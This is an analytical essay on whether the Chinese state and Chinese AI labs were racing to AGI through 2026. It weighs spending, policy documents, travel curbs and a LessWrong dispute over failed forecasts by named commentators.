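Some Chinese labs are doing what American companies would call self-improvement, without using the word. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed lab, described a system that feeds records of an agent's work back into its training. The institute claimed that the system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 MiniMax said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. Qian concludes that Western analysts who search Chinese speeches for "AGI" will miss this kind of work. This seriously weakens the argument that China wasn't racing because its leaders hardly mentioned AGI.

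### What they spent

These are the main commitments, with American ones for comparison. The figures come from ChinaTalk and Chan.

| Who | What for | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Cloud and AI hardware, three years from 2025 | 380 billion yuan ($52 billion) | $17.5 billion |
| Bank of China | The whole AI industry, five years from 2025 | 1 trillion yuan ($140 billion) | $28 billion |
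| State chip fund, third round | Chinese chipmaking | $47 billion | Not given |
| National venture capital fund | New industries, including robotics | $138 billion | Not given |
| Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project | Computing power for AGI | Not given | $100 billion (intended) |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | AI spending planned for 2026 | $650 billion | $650 billion |

Alibaba planned to spend more in three years than it had in the previous ten, but the four American companies planned to spend an average of $162 billion each in 2026, about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Alibaba would exceed its original plan, which would narrow the difference a little.

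Together, the Alibaba and Bank of China programmes come to about $45 billion a year, or 7% of what the four American companies planned. This leaves out ByteDance, Tencent and the state telephone companies, which also build data centres, so it isn't a comparison between the two countries.

The Bank of China's trillion-yuan programme is the best candidate for state funding of an AI race. The bank's chairman announced it in front of all the major ministries, at an event co-chaired by the head of Zhipu. He called large models a pillar of national security and named computing centres in eight national hubs as a priority. But the programme also covers robots, drones, biomanufacturing and new materials, and part of it consists of insurance, leasing and loans that the bank expects to be repaid. ChinaTalk doubts that cautious state banks would bet on AGI.

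Money was even tighter for start-ups. Leaving aside DeepSeek, which had no outside investors, none of the main Chinese start-ups was worth more than $3.3 billion in early 2025, while investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. If the Chinese government had been in a hurry to reach AGI, these companies would have been an obvious place to put its money. Several state-led funds did invest in Zhipu in March 2025, but ChinaTalk did not expect the sums to make much difference. Zhipu and MiniMax have since gone public.

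Spending is better evidence of the government's aims than of the companies', because a company that can't get enough chips can't spend much on them, however ambitious it is.

### Passports and permissions

The government has also tightened restrictions on foreign travel by people who build AI. In March 2025 it reportedly advised AI executives not to travel to the United States (The Decoder, *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*). By May 2026 some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed approval for any foreign trip, according to anonymous sources in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times (*China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*). Officials chose whom to restrict based on their importance to the country as well as their rank.

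In September, Bloomberg's sources said the government had extended its travel curbs to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives (The Business Times, *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent*, 2026). New rules allowing exit bans over threats to industrial and technological security took effect the same month.

The government intervened in companies too. It ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI developer that had moved from China to Singapore, and reportedly barred two of Manus's founders from leaving China. InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, reported that China's internet regulator was investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed their users' questions to Anthropic's Claude.

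Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that, as of that summer, the heads of Chinese labs felt no official pressure to stop publishing their models, although the press had already reported that Beijing was considering limits on exporting the most advanced ones.

China has long restricted the travel of nuclear scientists, so these rules for AI researchers show how much AI has come to matter to its leaders. They are the strongest evidence that official priorities have changed since 2023. They may also lead good engineers to avoid companies that would confine them to China. But the reports describe researchers who stay in competing companies and work on whatever their employers choose, rather than being assembled for a project.

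### Wide use, or quiet mobilisation

In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between two invented characters, a "Believer" who thought China was racing to AGI and a "Skeptic". ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially about the government. It found no central AGI project and no sign that senior officials expected AGI soon. The Believer's best argument was that DeepSeek had begun to change things. ChinaTalk said it would reconsider if the government or big investors began concentrating resources and also changed their tone.

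In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China in September 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers didn't think AGI was imminent. These advisers saw current methods as a step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke limited their claim to the present, writing that China "does not appear to be racing" and is "not presently racing". The 2023 denials would have held up better if they had been limited in the same way.

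Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers wanted a general-purpose technology for factories, hospitals and offices rather than AGI. Graylin, who spent decades running technology businesses in China, thinks that the two countries have different goals. He writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that neither government had much idea of what DeepSeek was doing before it became famous. If Beijing had been racing to build AGI in 2024, it would presumably have known what China's best AI lab was doing. Graylin also acknowledges that the state can steer these companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, likewise describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms that they can monitor and steer.

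The Jamestown Foundation argues that China can pursue both wide use of AI and AGI, because each supports the other. Selling AI to industry, it says, brings in money and political support, and frontier research gives China general intelligence that no foreigner can cut off. This is a fair objection to the sceptics, because putting AI in factories doesn't prevent anyone from building AGI, and American companies do both. But here the foundation shows only that Beijing's policies are compatible with an AGI goal. For evidence that Beijing has that goal, it reads AGI into phrases such as "frontier" and "new-generation AI".

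A second article in The Wire China, from September 2026, said it was a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic growth meant it was indifferent to AGI. The article cited how Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had shocked people who thought Chinese labs weren't aiming for the frontier. Those models are good evidence that the labs were aiming for it, but much weaker evidence about the government's aims, for the same reason that R1 was.

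A small secret AGI project would leave little trace in public documents. A national mobilisation would be harder to hide, because Beijing uses these documents to tell thousands of provincial officials, bankers and managers what to work on. It promoted chip development with emphatic language and large funds, but nothing comparable exists for AGI.

Qian describes Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is near and will change everything. This description fits the documents best. Qian also thinks that scientists who want AGI are gaining influence. The Five-Year Plan's list of promising technologies closely resembles what some of them had said in speeches in 2024 and 2025. The description was right in March 2026 but may therefore not hold until 2030.

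### Verdict for each kind of race

There is no public evidence up to December 2026 that the Chinese state was racing to AGI. The government increased its support for AI, mentioned AGI in a national plan and restricted the travel of leading researchers, but it did not concentrate money, chips and people on reaching AGI first. Wang's comparison with the Apollo programme therefore **failed** for 2023, when the industry ministry was planning data centres with 1,024 chips. Helberg's claim in November 2024 that China was racing towards AGI also **failed** if he meant the government. Beijing does have the kind of programme they described for chips, and a country that later decided to race for AGI would need one.

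Eva_B's claim that the party had no interest in reaching AGI by scaling language models **partly held**. No national plan or budget in 2023 had that purpose, but the Politburo had already called for developing 通用人工智能 ("general artificial intelligence"), so "no interest" was too strong. Gwern's second-hand report that China had no Manhattan Project for AGI and wasn't putting much money into AI also **partly held**. There was no such project, but Gwern's claim about money left out the chip fund. The biggest commitments to AI itself, however, came two or three months after Gwern wrote.

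Some Chinese companies were racing to build AGI, so Eva_B was wrong to flatly deny that there was any AGI race. DeepSeek named AGI as its goal in 2023, and by early 2025 Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and Alibaba had done so too. Helberg's sentence is true of these companies, though they had far less money than their American rivals. Other Chinese companies had little interest in AGI or doubted that anyone knew how to build it.

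China is racing in reaction to its rivals, at least in chips and in protecting technology. Triolo finds the new Five-Year Plan sharper and more concerned with security than its predecessor, which predates the American export controls. When Beijing promised "extraordinary measures", a Communist Party journal justified them by pointing to American and European chip subsidies. Trivium China read that as permission for officials to be bolder. The American AI Action Plan and the Chinese plan also use similar language about winning a strategic competition.

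Tegmark's forecast that China would race if the West pursued the entente strategy cannot be tested yet. American companies were racing, but the US government did not lead a coalition of democracies in building AI, and it approved H200 sales to China instead of consistently denying the country chips.

The claim that Chinese officials were cautious about AI was partly right. Chinese leaders had other priorities, and they talked about keeping AI under human control more consistently than Trump did. But people who wanted a pause were wrong to take this as a sign that Beijing would accept slower progress. Ding Xuexiang's remark about unrestrained competition is the closest thing on record to such a promise, and the government's support for AI grew every year after he made it.

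## The argument over who had been wrong

In 2025 a first-time poster on LessWrong accused the forum's users of getting China wrong and then failing to admit it. *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* alleges "a systematic underestimation" of China's technical ability, of the priority it gave to AI, and of its capacity to advance under heavy government involvement. The poster, who claimed to be a game theorist, thought the mistakes were all in the same direction and asked how many readers had supported a pause because of them.

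Leahy and Lovely, who were both on the author's list, replied. They and their critic argued mostly about what the original statements had meant, and much less about what DeepSeek had done.

### Whether the list shows a pattern

The post lists bad predictions by Leahy, Eva_B, Yudkowsky, Barnard, Lovely and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, among others. It also names four users who made good predictions or kept an open mind. The list can't show a systematic bias, because the critic picked the entries for having failed. To find a bias, somebody would have to collect all the forum users' predictions about China and count the errors in both directions.

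A reader asked which specific claim had been wrong and what people should believe instead. The critic eventually answered that three claims were "demonstrably untrue": that the Communist Party puts stability first, that it puts censorship first, and that China is behind in AI. By the rules applied to everyone else, this answer failed, because in 2025 companies still had to test their chatbots for forbidden political content before release, and no Chinese model led Epoch's index. As evidence that China was ahead, the critic offered a 2018 newspaper article about research papers, patents and funding, none of which measures how good a model is.

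Another commenter gave a fairer summary. People had been wrong to think Chinese AI was too far behind to matter, and they were surprised that Chinese models were open instead of coming from a secret state project. The critic also believed it was pointless for the West to slow down because China would not follow, but the commenter pointed out that this was still only a theory. R1 couldn't settle it because the West hadn't slowed down.

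The underestimation wasn't limited to people worried about AI. *How DC Missed DeepSeek* says its author never heard the company mentioned in Washington in 2024. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, hardly anyone in the West except obsessive AI professionals had heard of DeepSeek six months before it became famous. A wish to play down the race can't explain why people who wanted to win it missed DeepSeek too, but it may explain some of the silence afterwards. One commenter guessed that, in the weeks between V3 and R1, opponents of a race had been slow to point out China's progress because doing so might speed the race up.

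The investor Kai-Fu Lee claimed to have been right. *DeepSeek Panic at the App Store* quotes him recalling his prediction, in his book *AI Superpowers*, that the United States would lead in breakthroughs while China would be better and faster at engineering. The prediction about breakthroughs has held for language models, but the one about engineering is harder to judge. DeepSeek's engineering was excellent, but American companies don't publish enough about theirs to compare.

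### Leahy's defence

Leahy replied that his remark about "no appreciable risk from non-Western countries" had described the situation when he made it. He wrote that only American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had been stoking a race to AGI at that time, and that others had now joined in, which he had tried to prevent. He compared himself to someone who says in 2006 that there is no recession and is told in 2008 that he was wrong.

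The comparison doesn't fit Leahy's remark, because he was talking about a risk, which concerns the future, and not about whether a country is in recession now. Someone who saw no appreciable risk of a recession in 2006 would have made a bad forecast. Leahy's remark was wrong if it covered the two years before R1. It may have been right if he meant only the next few months, but the quotation doesn't give a time frame. One commenter who defended him against the critic's tone still granted that the remark had turned out wrong.

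The critic then asked Leahy several times whether he had changed his mind, and took his silence for a no, but Leahy had already done so in print. In a Spectator article published shortly after R1's release, *DeepSeek shows the stakes for humanity couldn't be higher*, he called the model the latest event in the race to AGI. He wrote that without restrictions any American innovation would reach other countries within a few months, which made talk of a lead "a fleeting illusion". He wanted an international ban on developing superintelligence, with each side monitoring the other.

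Leahy gave different explanations for the spread of the race in the Spectator and on LessWrong. In the Spectator, he said that engineering tricks are simple and spread quickly. On LessWrong, he said that Americans had talked the race into existence. If the tricks spread by themselves, talking less about a race would not have stopped DeepSeek from copying o1's approach, though American companies holding back on research might have.

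### A company, a country and a fast follower

Lovely replied that the critic had misread him, since he had claimed only that the commission's report contained no evidence of a Chinese race to AGI. Nobody in the thread cited a passage from the report that proved him wrong.

But his headline, *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, had gone further, implying that there was no arms race until the hawks made one. The comment by Gwern that he had added to the article went further still. He conceded in *Why Were We Wrong About China and AI?* that Gwern's point about China's lack of interest and investment no longer held up so well, and that DeepSeek had made the Communist Party more interested in AGI.

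He still didn't think DeepSeek showed that "China" was racing. He said the United States wasn't racing either, since only some of its companies were. This is consistent, but it makes the denial much less reassuring. People who feared a race in 2023 were mostly afraid of what OpenAI and its competitors would do, with or without a government programme, and his definition of a country "racing" leaves that danger out.

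Other commenters said that China was a fast follower and that everyone had expected this. "Did anyone suggest that China would not be able to fast-follow American AI?" one of them asked. Eva_B had, by expecting Chinese models either to stay weak or to disappear by government order, and trailing by "years, not months" isn't fast following either. The defence works for Gwern, who did expect fast following, but not for everyone on the list.

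### Why they couldn't agree on a test

The critic asked Lovely for a criterion they could both accept in advance, so that they wouldn't still be arguing about terminology later. Lovely offered his test of concentrated government computing power and invited the critic to suggest thresholds. The critic suggested none and rejected the test, saying that a race didn't need centralised investment and that China had "obviously caught up" whatever anyone called it.

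Another reader had the same problem when asking for evidence that Chinese labs or the party wanted AGI, rather than useful AI that kept up with the West. The critic cited the quality and openness of Chinese models, and the reader answered that a company can want a good language model without believing in AGI. Lovely treated racing as something a government does, while the critic judged it by how good a country's models are, so no fact about DeepSeek could have settled their disagreement. Neither proposed checking whether the companies say they want AGI and spend accordingly, which is the obvious test for a company race.

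The critic had a good reason for caring more about capability than intent. Many on the forum think that any developer that builds AGI without knowing how to control it puts everyone in danger. If they are right, it matters little whether the developer had orders from Beijing, and a lab that releases a strong model for anyone to download matters more than a cautious speech. But this argument implies that people were wrong to focus on China's intentions, not that they had misjudged those intentions.

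### Gwern's three questions

Gwern had already done what the critic wanted. In his November 2024 essay, he asked readers to check after six, twelve and eighteen months whether the world looked like his account or like that of someone such as Alexandr Wang.

| Date | Question | Answer | What would have counted against Gwern |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Where did the result that everyone is rushing to imitate come from? | The idea from the United States, the published method from China | A Chinese result that others copied |
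| November 2025 | Is the world's best AI data centre in mainland China? | No | A Chinese data centre better than any American one |
| May 2026 | Is a Chinese model undeniably the best for the hardest tasks? | No | A Chinese model well ahead of every Western one |

**May 2025.** Gwern also asked whether people would be reading research in Mandarin or in English. They were reading it in English, but that didn't support either side, because DeepSeek publishes its technical papers in English. His question about imitation was a much better test, and the result went largely against him. OpenAI had kept o1's training method private, so R1 was the model researchers could copy. Gwern's *'DeepSeek' directory*, his reading list on the company, includes several papers from that spring on training models to reason through reinforcement learning.

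Chinese companies were imitating too. Zhang Chi, a researcher who joined ByteDance in early 2025, says in the podcast *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab* that almost his whole department was then trying to build its own reasoning model. By its own standard, the company had thought it was level with OpenAI's GPT-4o until another Chinese lab's model showed otherwise.

In November 2025, Huawei's largest known site was a small fraction of the size of the leading American ones. Around then, Scott Alexander estimated in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* that America had ten times China's total computing power, and he saw no Chinese equivalent to the American building boom.

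DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026. Horowitz wrote in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* that American models remained ahead. The programmer Simon Willison called V4 "almost on the frontier, a fraction of the price". Kimi K3 came out in July, too late to be evidence about the state of the race in May. Even then, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) said only that it might rival the best American systems.

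Gwern therefore did badly on the first question and got two clear passes, but both passes were easy. Gwern would have failed the last question only if China had a model that was "substantially, undeniably better" than anything from the West, and would have passed whether Chinese models were five years behind or exactly level. The question about data centres was nearly as easy, because even a government determined to reach AGI could hardly have built the world's best data centre within a year while American rules restricted its supply of chips.

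The questions also tested only part of the disagreement. Gwern was answering people who said that China was six months behind and would soon leap ahead. He too expected it to be "just 6 months behind", but he disputed that it would leap ahead, so asking whether China would take the lead was a reasonable way to separate the two views. The questions couldn't test his explanation that Chinese companies lacked the will to attempt anything difficult.

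That explanation fared worse than the forecast. He had written that open models such as DeepSeek's had nothing in them "to really stir the animal spirits", and two months later one of them set off a stock-market panic. He had asked where the will was at Alibaba, which announced its 380 billion yuan programme in February 2025. He ends his essay by asking readers whether what they now see would have surprised them in November 2024. In January 2025, most people who had accepted his account of DeepSeek would have had to answer yes.

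A question that could have gone either way would have been whether the best Chinese model was less than three months behind in May 2026. Gwern still deserves some credit, because he put dates on his questions and the other writers didn't. The dates made his errors easy to check, which is partly why they are visible.

### Whether American race talk sped China up

Leahy's claim that Americans brought the race into being is a claim about cause. It needs more than the observation that Americans talked about a race and China later did more. If American talk or chip controls caused the change, the record should show that:

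1. Chinese effort was lower before the American action.
2. It rose soon afterwards.
3. The people who decided on it gave the American action as a reason.
4. No other event explains the rise as well.

Chips come closest to meeting all four conditions. The controls made China's already existing chip effort a higher priority for the government, and a Communist Party journal used foreign chip subsidies to justify the effort. Steve Hsu reported from his 2024 visit that the controls had caused "a coalescence of effort", according to the transcript in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*. Before the controls, Chinese companies that could buy from Nvidia had little reason to buy a worse local chip. By 2026 DeepSeek had optimised V4 for Huawei's Ascend chips, which Harvard Kennedy School calls a striking departure from the company's earlier models.

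Washington's approval of H200 sales was also a rough test of the reverse case. If American restrictions alone had sustained China's chip programme, Beijing should have relaxed its efforts once they loosened. Instead it discouraged companies from buying the chips. This is consistent with a race that began as a reaction to the controls, because a government that has lost a supplier once may not trust it again. It is also consistent with Beijing having always wanted independence, with the controls only strengthening that aim.

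The evidence is much weaker for the companies that build models. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek the View from China* dates DeepSeek's founding to July 2023, and Liang's hedge fund had already announced that it was building language models when he gave an interview that May. The commission's call for a Manhattan Project and Wang's advertisement came too late to have caused R1. Some American warnings came earlier, including a 2021 report from a national commission under Eric Schmidt. But ChatGPT appeared between that report and DeepSeek's founding, and is a simpler explanation.

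After R1, Chinese labs reacted mainly to one another. ByteDance's department changed course because of a Chinese competitor. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher quoted in Willison (2025), wrote that some of the labs then releasing top models had begun that work only after DeepSeek. ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* found that Chinese engineers and executives repeatedly gave DeepSeek's example as their reason for publishing models openly.

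In *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, a Chinese engineer replying to Dario Amodei went further, arguing that ordinary economic forces produced DeepSeek and that by 2024 or 2025 any team with enough money and engineering skill could have done the same. He was arguing against export controls, so he had a reason to make the result look inevitable, and few teams with money managed it. But his account fits the dates better than the idea of a race does.

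Chinese government support for AI also grew in 2025, after both R1 and a wave of American talk about winning the AI race, so the timing doesn't show how much each contributed.

China's influence on the American debate is easier to document than the reverse. According to Transformer, American fears of losing an AI race began in 2017, when China published its national plan. After R1, the White House adviser David Sacks said the model showed that Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order on AI. Amodei published an essay that *DeepSeek Don't Panic* summarizes as a call for America to race to AGI and gain a decisive advantage over China. R1 strengthened the American case for racing within days, even though DeepSeek was acting on its own.

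The claim that Americans caused China to speed up its AI development was partly right. American export controls sped up the Chinese chip programme. American companies also drew Chinese companies into the contest, chiefly by releasing ChatGPT and o1, which showed them what was possible. There is little evidence that talk about a race drew them in.

### Who changed their mind

Besides Leahy and Lovely, at least one commenter in the LessWrong thread changed position, even as the critic complained that nobody had. The commenter had assumed that DeepSeek was merely distilling OpenAI's models, but after a short exchange accepted that China had many good researchers and more than one good company. Gwern, whom the critic also challenged, did not reply in the thread, and as of June 2026 he had not added a correction to his essay.

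Ding's emphasis shifted before R1. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (December 2024), an interviewer asked him what the "illusion" in his article with Toner and Xiao had been. He said it was the belief that China was poised to overtake the United States, when it was still a fast follower. That part of the article has held up.

By then his main interest was diffusion, or how widely a technology spreads through an economy. Kuo (2025), in *Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, interviewed him on the subject two months after R1's release. In early 2026 he told the South China Morning Post that a "diffusion marathon" lasting decades would decide the contest, according to a copy of the interview in *China vs. USA* (2026). On that view, a gap of a few months between the best models matters little in either direction, so he was changing the subject more than retracting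 his earlier position.

Toner became interim head of CSET in 2025. ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) discusses a trip she made to China and how Beijing was "thinking (and not thinking) about AI", a subject her 2023 article did not cover.

People who had warned of a Chinese sprint to AGI also began to describe a different contest. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the commission that had wanted a Manhattan Project, warns that cheap open models and China's factories strengthen each other. Companies use the models in manufacturing, logistics and robotics, which produces data about the real world. Horowitz likewise thought that whether V4 had closed the gap was "the wrong question". Another contributor to the same collection still cared about the gap, and argued that tighter controls could give the United States a lead of "years, not months", a phrase that in 2023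 had described the lead it supposedly already had.

### Cheap rules instead of no race

Advocates of regulation needed a new answer to "What about China?" once Chinese models were only months behind. Scott Alexander offered one in late 2025. He accepted for the sake of argument that there was a race and tried to show that safety rules would cost too little to determine who won.

He considered the bills then under discussion, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They would make the largest companies publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. He estimated that two non-profits that do such tests had budgets of about $5 million and $15 million a year, so he allowed $25 million for a company to do its own. He expected training GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion, so the tests would come to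 0.1% of that. People at AI labs told him that staff time and delay would raise the figure to about 1%. He added another 1% for the rules that advocates might ask for next.

A 2% cost reduces a tenfold advantage in computing power to a 9.8-fold one. Alexander thought a tenfold advantage was worth one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage is worth the same amount of time, the rules would set the United States back three to six days.

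He compared this with decisions about chips. He cited a projection that the United States would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued. Selling China the chips then under discussion would cut the ratio to about two to one. Some people who said safety rules would hand China the lead also supported those sales, and he thought they could not be taking the race very seriously.

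The conclusion depends on the 1–2% estimate. Alexander also considered a case with ten rules that each cost 10%. The tenfold advantage would then shrink to about fourfold, a loss of five to ten months, which is as much as the whole measured lead over Chinese models. He admitted that broader rules, such as a Colorado law requiring yearly assessments from anyone who uses AI to make important decisions, could slow the spread of AI through schools, hospitals and small companies.

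The argument also justifies less than "no race" was meant to justify. With a lead of only a few months, the United States can still adopt rules that cause little delay and stay ahead, but it cannot take a long pause on its own. Alexander noted that most people who want a pause want a mutual one, under a treaty. He also expected China to compete seriously in computing power by about 2035, so his numbers apply only until then.

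In May 2026, Trump cancelled the signing of an AI security order a few hours before it was due to take place, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, which set up voluntary government testing 30 days before a model's release instead of 90. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace replied in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (2026) that China had had the world's most burdensome AI rules for four years and had largely caught up during that time.

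Sheehan did not claim that the rules had helped, and wrote that they had led some companies to give up on generative AI in favour of industrial uses. But he thought that money, researchers and computing power mattered far more than regulation, and that they had also let American companies regain some ground over the past year. He also credited Beijing for writing narrow rules, revising them often, and having officials meet companies regularly to learn about the technology.

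In 2023, supporters of AI regulation argued that America could regulate without falling behind because China's strict rules suggested that China would stay behind. In 2026, they drew the same conclusion from nearly the opposite premise, that China's progress under those rules suggested regulation doesn't make a country fall behind. Readers therefore have reason to suspect that these supporters would have found an argument either way. Still, the later argument fits what happened in China much better.

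China's experience has limits as evidence for American policy. Chinese labs were following, and a follower that can copy a proven method may lose less from a delay than the company trying to find the method. Because China's rules exempt research, its experience shows that a country can require tests before release and still make rapid progress, but not that it could do so while limiting what companies train.

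## What the episode shows about forecasting Chinese intentions

The doubters and their opponents were both predicting what the Chinese government would decide, which is harder than predicting how good Chinese companies' models will be. Anyone can download R1 and test it, but few people outside the Politburo know what its members think of AGI.

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) offers several explanations of how rivals misjudge each other. Sarah Kreps starts from the security dilemma, the mechanism behind a reactive race. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis traced this dilemma to states' difficulty in telling defensive preparations from offensive ones. Kreps thinks the two are harder to tell apart with AI than they were with nuclear weapons. Outsiders could count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in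 data, private code and computing clusters. Companies also do most of the leading work, and their plans may differ from their government's.

In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI often work the same way, so someone who finds a large computing cluster may not know what it is for. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival, whether or not it is true. A mistaken forecast can therefore affect policy as much as a correct one.

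### Reading intentions from capabilities

The critic on LessWrong treated strong Chinese models as proof that China was racing. Some doubters had earlier made the reverse mistake of taking China's chip shortage as a sign that it wasn't racing.

Intelligence analysts call evidence diagnostic if it is much more likely under one explanation than under another. R1 was diagnostic about Chinese companies but not about the Chinese government. Bayes' rule, which gives the right size for a change of mind, shows how much this matters. The probabilities below are illustrative, not estimates:

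| | State race | Company race |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before R1 | 20% | 50% |
| Chance of a model like R1 if there is such a race | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of a model like R1 if there is not | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| Belief after R1 | 24% | 91% |

The chance that there is a state race and R1 appears is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The chance that there is no state race and R1 appears is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Since R1 did appear, the updated probability of a state race is 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.32), or about 24%. For the company race, the same calculation gives 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025), or about 91%.

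R1 is little evidence about whether the Chinese government was racing, because a hedge fund could pay for such a model without government help. It is strong evidence that at least one Chinese company was trying to build the best general models, because R1 would be hard to explain if none were.

Someone who thinks that no Chinese lab could have built R1 without state support will reject the figure of 0.4 as too high. With a figure of 0.1, R1 would raise the belief in a state race from 20% to 56%. People who disagree about what R1 showed should therefore argue about how well a Chinese lab could do by itself. DeepSeek's money came from its parent company, which suggests that the figure should be high.

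### Treating China as one actor

Chinese AI companies behave like rivals, and War on the Rocks describes how they undercut each other and poach each other's staff. In May 2024 ByteDance cut the price of its Doubao model by 99%, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent followed within days. Two years later DeepSeek announced a permanent 75% price cut for V4 Pro. Herman, writing for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, instead describes Chinese efforts as "centralized and regimented", in contrast to an American AI industry of more than 67,000 companies. A government that wanted its best labs to pool their work would have good reason to stop the price cuts and poaching.

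Eva_B made the same mistake in the other direction, by inferring what every Chinese developer would do from the party's fear of instability. After its staged debate, ChinaTalk concluded that the question "Is China racing to AGI?" was flawed, because China is not a single actor and its founders, officials and investors wanted different things.

Chinese companies are also not fully independent of their government, which made Meta undo its purchase of Manus and restricted researchers' travel. Forecasters need to predict separately what the companies will try to do and when the government would overrule them.

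### Taking a snapshot for a trend

The claim "years, not months" was out of date within 19 months, and Gwern's second-hand report that China wasn't putting much money into AI was out of date within about three months.

Intentions can change faster than capabilities, because a government can change its mind without building anything. Lohn (2026) told the US-China commission in April that China had limited reasons to steal American AI until recently, but that this was changing. The best models had begun to give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic had not made Mythos available, so China could find out what Mythos could do only by stealing it. The AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly found software flaws. A claim in 2024 that China wasn't trying very hard to steal models could therefore have been correct at the time and still a poor guide to 2026.

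The opposite mistake is to expect a sudden change to continue. In the spring of 2025, Xi had just met Liang and Chinese spending on AI was rising quickly. *AI 2027*, a scenario published that April by the AI Futures Project, depicted the Chinese government committing fully to an AGI race by mid-2026. Beijing instead spent that period mostly promoting the use of AI in industry.

### Believing officials when it is convenient

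Both sides found support in China's 2017 AI plan. Lovely pointed to its modest target for the size of the industry. The CSET paper *China's Advanced AI Research* emphasises the plan's goal of a "first mover advantage", which CSET takes to imply an ever-widening lead, because AI might become able to produce better versions of itself. Neither goal shows how much the government would give up to reach AGI.

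The two characters in ChinaTalk's debate were just as selective about later statements. Gao Wen, who heads Pengcheng Lab and once briefed Xi on AI, wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was moving from "weak" to "strong" forms and described it as a commanding height in the competition between great powers. The Believer quoted this as evidence of a race but dismissed Ding Xuexiang's remark about unrestrained competition as diplomacy. The Skeptic trusted Ding's remark and answered Gao's article by citing the industry ministry's plans for small data centres. Citing the plans was the better argument, because it compared words with spending.

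Scholars of international relations distinguish cheap talk, which a government could offer whatever it intended, from costly signals, which it would avoid unless it meant them. Ding's remark and Gao's article were both cheap talk. Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases was a costly signal because Chinese companies were short of computing power. Its large funds for chipmaking were another. Forecasters who apply the same test to alarming and reassuring statements are less able to pick the ones they like. A government can also stay silent whatever it intends, and Kreps suggests that China might see an advantage in secrecy.

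A government can try to lead the world in AI without aiming for AGI, so two witnesses who seemed to disagree about China's aims at a House hearing in April 2026 could both be right. Chan said Chinese policymakers were not trying to achieve AGI. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, spoke of China's "grand ambitions to overtake the United States by 2030", though he thought it lacked the ability.

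### Choosing the forecast that suits a policy

People who wanted to slow AI down tended to find that China was not racing, and people who wanted a bigger American effort tended to find that it was. ThePrint, which carried the Reuters story containing Helberg's claim, identifies him as an adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells software to the American military. In February, Axios (2025) asked another member of the commission, Michael Kuiken, what its proposed AGI project would involve. He began by saying that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed" and that the United States had to get there first. An argument that assumes everyone is pursuing AGI does not require separate evidence that China is.

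One way to test a policy based on such a forecast is to ask whether it would still make sense if the opposite were true. Miles Brundage's case for safety standards, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, largely passes this test. He argues that competition between companies already leads them to cut corners, and notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all state that they may relax their safeguards if others do. That would be a problem even if China had no AI industry. The case for slowing down alone because China was not racing, however, depended on the forecast being right.

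### How the forecasts of a Chinese race did

Helberg's claim that China was racing towards AGI was true of some companies but not of the government. The quotes in Martina and Tong's (2024) Reuters story don't make clear which he meant.

The commission was more careful. According to The Decoder, its report called the two countries "neck and neck" across emerging technologies but put the United States ahead in AI models, a judgement that held. The technology chapter, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), stated plainly that China's party-state drives quantum research, but on AI the commission wrote of state-led and "seemingly private" efforts, which is too vague to test. The commission's definition of AGI was also contradictory, as Obsolete pointed out. It included systems as good as people but also required them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so nobody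 could say when a country had won the race to AGI.

By November 2025 the commission's priorities had changed, and its top recommendation was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. A year later it told Congress that China still had far less computing power than the United States and that the Chinese military was seeking Nvidia's best chips, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). Like the Chinese military contracts of 2020, these claims are not evidence of a plan for AGI.

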